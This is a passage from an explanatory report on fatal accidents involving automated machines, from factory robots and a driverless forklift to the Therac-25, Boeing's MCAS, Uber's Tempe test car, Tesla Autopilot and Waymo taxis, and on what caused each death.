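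This robot had slightly more choice than the die-casting robot of 1984, since a sensor reading determined whether it loaded a part or waited. In that minimal sense, a wrong choice killed Holbrook. But better sensing of the fixture would not have made her safe. If she had cleared the fault by removing the hitch, the fixture would have been empty, and the loading rule would have correctly sent the robot in with the next part. The line could detect people only through its doors and buttons, and the loading rule did not account for a person standing at the fixture.

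Programmers had written that rule, and within hours of the accident they changed it so that opening any door stopped all the zones around it. This would probably have saved Holbrook, since she had entered zone 150 through its door. The change turned off more robots when a door opened, but did not improve their ability to recognise people or make decisions.

The family blamed a "malfunctioning" robot in their 2017 complaint, according to Courthouse News. The lawyers Alexander and Stegmaier write in a commentary on the ruling that the robot was performing as programmed. Both descriptions may be partly right, because the robot could have run its program correctly on an incorrect sensor reading. Judge Jarbou allowed a claim to proceed against Prodomax, the company that built the line. She considered Holbrook's shortcut foreseeable, mostly because the walls were easy to climb when lowered.

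### The driverless forklift

A death at a water-bottling company in Washington State in December 2015 depended much more directly on what a machine sensed. The company's driverless forklifts navigated the warehouse using lasers and reflectors. According to Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues (2019), in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, a forklift stopped and sounded an alarm when it detected something in its path. It restarted by itself once the obstruction was gone, unless somebody had pressed the emergency stop.

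A 45-year-old dock coordinator heard the alarm. Investigators think a strip of plastic had torn off a pallet and caught on the forklift's forks, and that he bent or knelt under them to pull it free without first pressing the emergency stop. He was probably outside the area the sensor covered. When the plastic came away, the forklift detected nothing in front of it and resumed work. The raised forks came down and crushed him against the vehicle.

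The forklift chose between waiting and moving without human approval, and killed the victim when it moved. It worked as its designers intended. They had programmed it to continue when its sensor reading was clear, but the sensor could not detect the space where someone removing an obstruction was likely to be. Pressing the emergency stop beforehand could have prevented the death, but once the forks began to drop, the victim had no time to react.

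The rule was also easy to misunderstand. A vehicle that stops for obstacles appears to protect the people around it, so a worker might reasonably assume that it would stay stopped while he was there. A forklift that required somebody to press a button after every stop would have been safer in this situation, though it would have stood idle for longer. The state investigators focused instead on employers, recommending that they include the manufacturer's safety requirements in their own procedures, train workers in them and make spot checks.

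### Two deaths in South Korea

In November 2023 a robot killed a man in his forties at a vegetable-sorting plant in South Gyeongsang province. He worked for a robotics company and was checking the robot's sensor before a test run. Problems with the sensor had already delayed the test by two days. The robot, which was used to lift boxes of peppers onto pallets, seized him and pushed him against a conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest. The news agency Yonhap, citing police, reported that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box.

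If that report is right, the machine's error was about the victim himself, unlike in Holbrook's case. It detected a man and handled him as a box. Whether this resembles a modern AI failure depends on how the sensor worked. A simple detector that senses only that an object is present cannot distinguish a man from a box, so a robot that relies on one will grip whatever arrives. A camera system trained on pictures of boxes might be able to make the distinction and still get it wrong. The phrase "failed to distinguish" fits both cases, but the first would be a limitation that an engineer could have found in the specifications, while the second would be an error in learned behaviour that might appear only in unusual conditions.

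Either way, he was a technician working within reach of a powered robot during testing, much like the contractor at Baunatal. Cutting the power would have protected him whichever kind of sensor he was checking, but he may have needed the power on to test it, and lockout is least useful for this kind of work.

Another man in his forties died in the same province in September 2026, after an accident at the Ottogi SF food factory in Goseong. Seol (설) (2026), in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* ("Robot restarted with worker still inside; worker in his forties dies"), reports that staff were testing a robotic system that stacked export goods on pallets when it developed a fault just before noon on 21 September. They stopped it, dealt with the problem and told the workers to leave the area. The man, a contractor's employee, was still inside, tidying the products on a pallet. Nobody noticed him before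 the system restarted and crushed his upper body. Surgeons operated on his fractured spine, but he died four days later.

The police and the labour ministry are investigating whether the companies broke safety laws. In Seol's account, people made the key decision when they restarted the machine without confirming that the area was empty. A sensor that could detect a man behind a stack of goods might have saved him, as might a padlock holding the power switch off, with the only key in his pocket.

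## Therac-25 and the Boeing 737 MAX: deaths from control software

Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, three of which were fatal. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after control software repeatedly pushed their noses down, and all 346 people on board died. In both cases, the software followed rules written by programmers rather than learned from data.

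The machines' joints and reach also had little to do with these deaths. The Therac-25 injured patients with a radiation beam while they lay still, and the Boeing software moved a single hinged surface on the tail.

### Two beams and a turntable

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator that sped up electrons to destroy tumours. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, installed eleven in the United States and Canada. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about them is incomplete. Leveson and Turner pieced together the fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from lawsuits and regulators' files.

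The Therac-25 had two treatment modes. For tumours near the surface, it used a weak electron beam that magnets spread out by sweeping it back and forth. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a target that converted the electrons into X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their energy.

A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. It had a third position, called field light, in which a mirror and a lamp showed the operator where the beam would land. The machine was not supposed to fire in this position. If it fired the strong beam with the turntable anywhere but the X-ray position, the electrons would reach the patient without passing through the target and filter.

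The earlier Therac-20 had guarded against this with mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the beam. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing some code from older models. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, but put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

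### The six overdoses

A typical single treatment is about 200 rads (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of those who receive it. In the six accidents Leveson and Turner describe, the radiation hit a much smaller area. The doses are estimates, some of them based on later simulations that gave very different results on different machines.

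| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Survived, but lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of her cancer in November; would have needed a new hip because of the overdose |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No figure, but lower than in 1987 | Survived with scarring and minor disability |
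| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of complications five months later |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose three weeks later |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications related to the overdose |

The two deaths in Tyler are the clearest cases. The man who died in Yakima already had terminal cancer. His family sued, claiming that the overdose had shortened his life and caused him unnecessary pain, and the case was settled out of court.

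### The editing fault

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler entered the settings for a man due to receive 180 rads of electrons. She typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, because most patients received X-rays. She moved the cursor up, changed the letter to "e" and pressed the return key until she reached the bottom of the screen. The screen showed the corrected settings and a message that the beam was ready.

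The program ran several tasks at once. One task read the mode and positioned the turntable. Another looked up the beam settings for that mode and then set a series of magnets, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to keep checking during this time whether the operator had edited the mode, but a programming error made it stop checking after the first magnet. If the operator then changed the mode from X-ray to electron and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up, the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam kept its X-ray settings. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

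The Therac-25 fired, paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. Its dose monitor showed only 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested, because the beam was too intense for the sensors to measure. She was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 such stoppages on some days.

The first burst felt to the patient like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the second one hit his arm. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken, so the operator did not know anything was wrong until the patient pounded on the door.

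AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction and suggested an electrical fault. The clinic found none and put the machine back into service. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction while treating another man, with the same result. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her until they could reproduce the malfunction, and discovered that it depended on how fast she typed. AECL reproduced it only after he explained this.

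### The counter that rolled over

The 1987 accident in Yakima had a different cause. The operator turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment, then gave the command to return it to the treatment position. Before firing, the program was supposed to confirm that the turntable had moved.

A stored number determined whether the program ran this check. If the number was zero, the program skipped the check; otherwise, it ran it. Each time the program went through its set-up routine, it added 1 to the number rather than setting it to a fixed value such as 1. The routine ran several hundred times before a treatment. The number occupied one byte of memory, which can hold only values from 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 returned it to 0. The program therefore skipped the check on every 256th pass.

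The operator gave the command at that moment. The machine fired at full energy with the mirror in the beam's path, and the screen showed no dose. After the machine paused, he told it to proceed, and it fired again. The patient may have received 10,000 rads instead of the intended total of 86. AECL corrected the fault by having the program store a fixed number.

### The missing interlocks

The Therac-20 had the same editing fault as the Therac-25, but it had never injured anyone. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class of students began using the machine, then stopped for months. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, he found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the fault. The machine's protective circuits then stopped the beam from turning on.

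Two machines had the same programming error, but people died only where the manufacturer had removed the hardware that made the error harmless. This comparison is unusually good evidence about what caused the Tyler deaths. Leveson (2017) used it in *The Therac-25* to argue that whether software is safe depends on the machine it controls.

After the Tyler accidents, AECL first sent clinics a letter telling them to remove the cap from the cursor key and tape over the contacts underneath. The US Food and Drug Administration objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger. After the 1987 accident, American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise clinics to stop routine treatment with the Therac-25 until it was modified. The modifications included a hardware interlock for the turntable and a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. Leveson and Turner wrote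 that "there is always another software bug", so they thought these safeguards mattered more than correcting the two known faults.

### What MCAS was for

The Boeing software was called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Boeing had fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s, and the engine housings changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first crash, Boeing added MCAS to meet certification rules on handling and to make the new model feel enough like the old one that pilots would not need simulator training.

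MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too steep, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. A small vane on each side of the fuselage measures the angle by turning with the airflow. MCAS controlled the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust, or "trim", the stabiliser to keep the aircraft steady without constantly pushing or pulling on the control column.

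The rule that MCAS followed was short:

1. Act only when the autopilot is off and the wing flaps are up.
2. If the angle of attack exceeds a threshold that depends on speed, tilt the stabiliser to push the nose down.
3. When the angle has fallen far enough, tilt the stabiliser back.
4. If the pilots use their electric trim switches, stop. If the angle still reads too high five seconds later, push the nose down again.

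The aircraft had two flight control computers, which alternated running MCAS from one flight to the next. Each used only the vane on its own side, so MCAS could not detect a faulty reading, even though a vane on the other side measured the same thing.

Boeing also had to disable an older safeguard whenever MCAS was active. On other 737s, pulling back on the control column prevents the stabiliser from pushing the nose down, but MCAS was meant to push the nose down even while a pilot was pulling back.

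### How its authority grew

In Boeing's original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft was certified, Boeing extended the system to improve handling near a stall at low speeds, and raised the limit at those speeds to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser moved about 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation now lasted about nine seconds instead of two. The limit applied to each activation separately, so several in a row could move the stabiliser much further.

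Boeing had classified unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic", and kept that rating after the change. A higher rating would have required engineers to trace systematically which single failures could trigger it, such as a bad reading from a vane. KNKT concluded that Boeing had never simulated an unwanted activation of the full 2.5 degrees, but KNKT's report also cites a Boeing evaluation that rated full activation at low speed as a minor hazard.

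In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser without simulating the bad vane reading that might cause this in a real flight, so the test pilots did not experience the other alarms that a faulty vane sets off. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but considered them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would fully correct each of them. They also assumed that pilots would begin to respond within three seconds.

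### Lion Air flight 610

A Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board. Mechanics had recently replaced its left vane, and the new one, which MCAS used on this flight, was misaligned by about 21 degrees. As the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's control column began to shake as a stall warning, and messages indicated that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed.

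MCAS became active about two minutes later, when the pilots retracted the flaps. It moved the stabiliser by 2.3 degrees over the next ten seconds. The pilots extended the flaps again, which eventually stopped MCAS, but later retracted them. The flight recorder then logged 21 activations in just over five minutes. The crew trimmed the nose back up each time, and the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet.

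The captain then handed control to the first officer, who had been looking through the emergency checklists. He also trimmed the nose up, but usually for only a second or two, which was not enough to undo what MCAS had done. Over four more activations, the trim indicator fell from 5.4 units to 0.3, where lower numbers mean more nose-down trim. He pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, above the 75 pounds that certification rules allow for a brief two-handed pull, and twice told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. By then it was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. Everyone on board died when it hit the sea.

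Another crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the night before. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit warned them that they were diving, and the captain cut power to the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches. When he restored the power, the nose dropped again, so he switched it off and the crew adjusted the stabiliser with a hand wheel all the way to Jakarta. The crew had taken 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. In the maintenance log, the captain reported the disagreeing instruments but did not mention the shaking column or the cutout switches, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

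### What pilots had been told

The Lion Air pilots had no training on MCAS and did not know how it worked. Boeing expected pilots to treat unwanted stabiliser movement as a "runaway stabiliser", an emergency with a memorised procedure that included using the cutout switches. KNKT thought this expectation unrealistic. Nothing in the cockpit connected the alarms to that procedure. The movement also stopped whenever the pilots used their trim switches, then started again.

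The 737 MAX was also supposed to display a message when its two vanes disagreed, but the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about a fifth of airlines had bought. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. Lion Air did not have the display. The message would not have told pilots what to do, but KNKT thought it would probably have led mechanics to the misaligned vane before the final flight.

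### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The second aircraft crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The Ethiopian investigators gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by an erroneous angle-of-attack reading, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*.

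American investigators disagreed with parts of this account. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, found that the vane had broken off after something hit it, probably a bird, and complained that the Ethiopian report had left out this evidence. It also said the report's finding about a lack of information on MCAS was misleading, because Boeing had informed all 737 MAX operators four months before the crash. According to AINonline's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps in Ethiopian Final Report on Max Crash* (2022), US authorities thought the report had not sufficiently considered the crew's performance. France's investigation agency, the BEA, listed "inappropriate actions by the crew" alongside the damaged vane and the activation of MCAS in its summary, *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*.

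These disputes are about why the vane failed and whether better flying could have saved the aircraft, not about what MCAS did. If the American account is right, the Ethiopian crash is even stronger evidence against Boeing's assumptions, because the crew lost control after a single vane broke, although their airline had received information about MCAS.

### Wrong settings and wrong information

The Therac-25 and MCAS failed in different ways. In Tyler, the operator had entered the right treatment, but the machine used a combination of settings that nobody had asked for. Its switches could detect the turntable's position, but the program apparently never compared that position with the strength of the beam. In the 1987 accident, the program skipped the check that would have shown the turntable was in the wrong place. Someone who read the code closely enough could have found both errors without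 knowing anything about a particular patient.

MCAS followed Boeing's specification correctly. The vane indicated that the nose was dangerously high, and lowering the nose would have been the right response if that had been true. The mistake was in the specification, which allowed one unverified reading to move the tail repeatedly. Leveson wrote in 2017, before either crash, that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements and very few from coding errors. MCAS fits that pattern, but the Therac-25 is an exception to it.

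In the 2015 deaths of Wanda Holbrook and the dock coordinator in Washington State, the robot and the forklift, like MCAS, followed their rules on incomplete or incorrect information. But nobody was trying to stop the robot or the forklift, whereas the pilots were trying to stop MCAS.

### Did MCAS make a decision?

A person chose the treatment on the Therac-25 and pressed the key that turned on the beam. The software could only allow or block the beam, and it allowed the beam when it should have blocked it. This was a choice in a minimal sense, but it was more like a broken interlock than a judgement about the patient.

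There is a stronger case that MCAS made a decision. It could leave the stabiliser alone, push the nose down by an amount that depended on the angle and speed, or return the stabiliser to its earlier position. It selected among these actions based on sensor readings, and no person approved the selection. The pilots countered it by trimming the nose up more than 20 times. After each correction MCAS waited five seconds, but it did not use the corrections to check whether its reading was wrong. With an accurate reading, it would have left the nose alone, so the crash depended on which action it selected. The die-casting robot of 1984, by contrast, would have made the same movement whether or not anyone was there.

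However, MCAS compared the reading from one vane with a threshold, as a thermostat does with temperature, and did not use the other vane. It did not weigh alternatives or model the state of the flight. Scharre and Horowitz would probably call it automatic, as they do the thermostat. On this view, Boeing's engineers made the decision years earlier, when they specified what the aircraft should do at a given angle, and MCAS only applied it.

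The second argument is right that MCAS was simple, but MCAS still made a choice. Engineers decided what it should do if the angle was too high, but MCAS itself determined, wrongly and from a single reading, that the angle was too high over the Java Sea that morning. It therefore had decision-making autonomy, though very little. A thermostat follows a rule of almost the same form, and with a bad sensor it makes a house cold. MCAS was dangerous because its rule controlled the tail of an airliner, and it killed 346 people.

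More capable software might have saved them. A program that compared the two vanes could have detected that they disagreed and left the stabiliser alone, even though it could not have identified which vane was wrong.

### Whether anyone could have stopped it

Nobody could have stopped the first burst from the Therac-25, because the beam did its damage in less than a second, but the second burst in Tyler was preventable. With a working intercom, the operator would probably have heard the patient before she pressed the key again, and an accurate dose reading would have shown her that she shouldn't press it. AECL also missed chances to prevent the later accidents. After the first Tyler overdose, its staff told Hager they knew of no other cases, although the company had investigated the Hamilton accident months earlier.

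The 737 MAX pilots had more time, and the cutout switches worked for the crew that flew the Lion Air aircraft the night before it crashed. After using the switches, pilots have to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser, and the investigation behind EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) included simulator tests of how much force this required. The pilots were in principle humans on the loop, but the crew on the Lion Air crash flight did not know that MCAS existed and had to work out what was moving the tail while the column shook, the instruments disagreed and air traffic control kept giving them new headings.

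## Deaths involving automated cars

Elaine Herzberg, 49, died on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Newsday (2023) described the crash as the first fatal collision involving a fully autonomous car, although an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. Drivers had already died in cars that did only part of the driving. Since Herzberg's death, taxis with nobody in the driver's seat have covered more than 270 million miles in American cities.

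MCAS only had to compare one reading with a threshold, whereas a car's software has to interpret the whole scene around it.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber had fitted its own automated driving system to a Volvo XC90. The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and predicted its path. If that path crossed the car's, the software was supposed to slow the car or steer it around the object.

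The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds before the crash from the car's records. Herzberg was already in the road when the radar first detected her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
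| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
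| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car slowed slightly in the last two seconds only because it was approaching a planned right turn. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and any goal assigned to its class. It expected a vehicle or bicycle to continue along its lane, and it treated an object classified as "other" as stationary because that class had no goal. Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored the earlier positions and treated Herzberg as a new object, so it could not tell from her movement that she was crossing the road.

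Even when the classification held for long enough to build up a new history, the software wrongly predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car, as a vehicle or cyclist would. It never classified her as a pedestrian. If it had, it might have predicted from her steady movement that she would cross, although Uber had not designed it to treat crossing as a pedestrian's likely goal away from a crosswalk.

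At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, it no longer could, and only hard braking could have prevented the collision. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking that hard, so that the software could check whether the hazard was real or the operator could take over. The company told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason.

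After that second, the car would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision without exceeding Uber's limit of 0.71 g, or 71 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

When the delay under this rule began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. According to the police, it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. By a rough calculation, that is enough to stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so without the delay the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

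The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had set it to switch off whenever the automated driving system was on. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its own system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre got similar results on a test track, using the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

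### The operator

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, keeping her hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. Video from inside the car shows that she spent about a third of the drive looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

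The car sounded no alert when the one-second delay began. Its only alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, when it was 74 metres away, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. Supervising a car is harder than driving it in one respect, because a supervisor who sees a person in the road also has to judge whether the car is about to brake by itself, as it normally does. Uber expected its operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, but waiting to see whether the car would brake would use up part of the two to four seconds.

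People are also bad at watching for rare failures. Researchers call this lapse of attention automation complacency, and the NTSB notes that it gets worse as the machine gets more reliable. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

Uber had removed a safeguard against operator distraction. Until about five months before the crash, each test car carried two operators, one to watch the road and another to record what the system did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. Its cameras could have shown operators using their phones, but supervisors told investigators they rarely reviewed the video.

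The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and failure to deal with automation complacency; Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing; and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired. Tests had found methamphetamine in Herzberg's blood.

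Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to ABC15, the plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Some scholars see cases like hers as examples of human supervisors taking the blame for a machine's failures.

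### The four questions in Tempe

In Tempe, the car's sensors detected Herzberg for 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software misinterpreted the data. The die-casting robot of 1984 could not detect a person at all, and the forklift in Washington State could not detect a man under its forks.

Uber's car could have slowed down, steered around the pedestrian or braked hard, but it kept going for more than four seconds because its software predicted that she would stay out of its way. This was a cause of her death. According to Uber, its revised software would have identified her correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). The estimate is Uber's own, but it is plausible because the original software had already detected her by then. The inattention of the car's operator, Vasquez, was also a cause, because an attentive operator could probably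 have corrected the car's mistake.

The car's behaviour was partly learned and partly set by rules that engineers wrote. Systems like this usually learn to classify objects from large numbers of examples, and the NTSB says their development relies on machine learning. Under the engineers' rules, a change of classification erased an object's history, the car delayed hard braking for a second, and it did not brake hard merely to soften an impact. After the crash, Uber changed all three rules and allowed the software to predict that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. A better classifier, or better rules for handling the existing classifier's output, might have saved Herzberg.

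The person behind the wheel could have stopped the car in time, but only by watching the road continuously and acting within a few seconds. Nothing else was in place to stop the car if she did not.

### Deaths in cars using Autopilot

Vasquez was a trained employee whose job was to supervise. Tesla's Autopilot requires ordinary drivers to do the same. It steers within a lane and keeps a set distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and respond to anything the system can't handle. The industry's standard classes this semi-autonomous system as driver assistance.

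Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, when a truck turned left across the highway in front of his Tesla Model S. Neither he nor the car braked, and the car went under the trailer. Tesla said that neither had detected the trailer's white side against a bright sky. The car's emergency braking was designed mainly to prevent rear-end collisions, and it did not respond to a trailer crossing its path. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed both the truck driver, for failing to give way, and Brown, for relying too heavily on Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system. It also recommended that six carmakers find better ways to detect whether drivers are paying attention.

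Walter Huang died in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018, five days after Herzberg. Autopilot steered his Tesla Model X out of its lane and into the triangular space between the motorway and an exit. The car then sped up and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. Investigators concluded that Autopilot steered there because of its limitations and that Huang did not respond, probably because he was playing a game on his phone. Tesla settled his family's lawsuit in 2024.

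Huang's death in California is a clearer example of a machine's action killing someone than the Florida death, because Autopilot created the danger by steering towards the barrier. In Florida, it failed to avoid a danger that a truck driver had created. An attentive driver could have corrected Autopilot's error in either case.

### The Benavides verdict

Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, was a bystander, unlike the two men, who were behind the wheel and had chosen to use Autopilot. On 25 April 2019, she was beside a parked Chevrolet Tahoe in Key Largo, Florida, when George McGee's Model S ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit the Tahoe. McGee had Autopilot on and had bent down to pick up his phone. The crash killed Benavides and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

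In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent at fault and McGee responsible for the rest. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had argued that McGee was entirely to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the car's speed.

If that is right, Autopilot was still steering but no longer controlled the speed. The jury could still hold Tesla partly responsible for selling a system that a driver could use on such a road while looking away. The verdict concerned the product's design and how Tesla presented it, so it did not require proof that the software had made a particular error.

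Tesla appealed, and on 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) ("Model S on autopilot kills bystander, Tesla ordered to pay $240 million: three attorneys general ask court to overturn verdict"). They asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation (from $200 million to about $129 million), which they said was the limit under Florida law. They also argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

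### How many crashes the regulator has counted

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, has required companies since 2021 to report crashes that occur while automated driving or driver assistance systems are in use or shortly afterwards. Its first figures for driver assistance, published in June 2022, covered 392 crashes from July 2021 to mid-May 2022. Six people died in these crashes, 273 of which involved Teslas.

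In April 2024 NHTSA closed a longer investigation into Autopilot, after reviewing 956 crashes up to August 2023. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system in ways that Tesla could have foreseen. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, which is more time than Vasquez would have had.

The two counts overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The first covers every manufacturer for less than a year, while the second covers only Tesla but goes back further. Neither includes crashes from 2024 onward. They also don't give the number of miles driven, so they don't show whether driver assistance made fatal crashes more or less likely.

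### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have no human supervisor in the front seat. Waymo, the largest American operator, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Reyes Law, a personal injury law firm, counted three fatal crashes involving Waymos through August 2026. It found that the records did not establish that a Waymo had caused any of the deaths.

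The first happened in San Francisco on 19 January 2025. A Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several vehicles stopped at a junction, including an empty Waymo waiting at a red light. Mikhael Romanenko, 27, died. According to Humanoid Liability, an anonymous online tracker of such incidents, police arrested the Tesla's driver on suspicion of vehicular manslaughter.

Boing Boing (2025) reported a second fatal crash in September 2025, in Tempe, the city where Herzberg died. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that had stopped for a pedestrian, and another vehicle then hit the motorcyclist and left the scene.

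The third was in Dallas on 7 August 2026. *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) and *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (Ardary, 2026) both reported that another vehicle hit the man before he hit the Waymo. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) gives a fuller account, based largely on information from Waymo. The robotaxi was travelling at 24 mph when it detected the man about 46 metres ahead, stepping into the road on the opposite side. It began to slow in case he crossed into its lane. An SUV travelling at about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone hit him from behind and threw him about nine metres. He struck the left rear side of the Waymo, which had slowed to about 5 mph, and died in hospital. Police said nobody was at fault.

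In Dallas, the Waymo predicted that a pedestrian might cross in front of it and slowed down before he reached its lane, which Uber's car had failed to do in Tempe.

### Involvement and causation

A car is involved in a fatal crash if it was one of the vehicles that collided. To say that the car caused the death, an investigator has to show that the person would probably have survived if the car had behaved differently. The Waymo in San Francisco was stationary at a red light, so an ordinary car in its place would have been involved in the same way. In Tempe in 2018, Herzberg would have survived if the car had braked in time.

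After the San Francisco crash, NBC Bay Area noted that NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, records how often driverless cars are in collisions but not who was at fault. Companies also don't have to report how many miles their cars drive, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an article from IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers. As with factory robots, the counts alone therefore don't show how dangerous each machine is.

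Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes reported by Waymo that occurred between August 2025 and March 2026 and in which someone was hurt or an airbag inflated. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. An earlier Understanding AI article, *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, examined 45 serious crashes. In the one that was most clearly Waymo's fault, a front wheel had come off. This mechanical failure was unrelated to the car's perception or decisions and could have happened to a car with a human driver.

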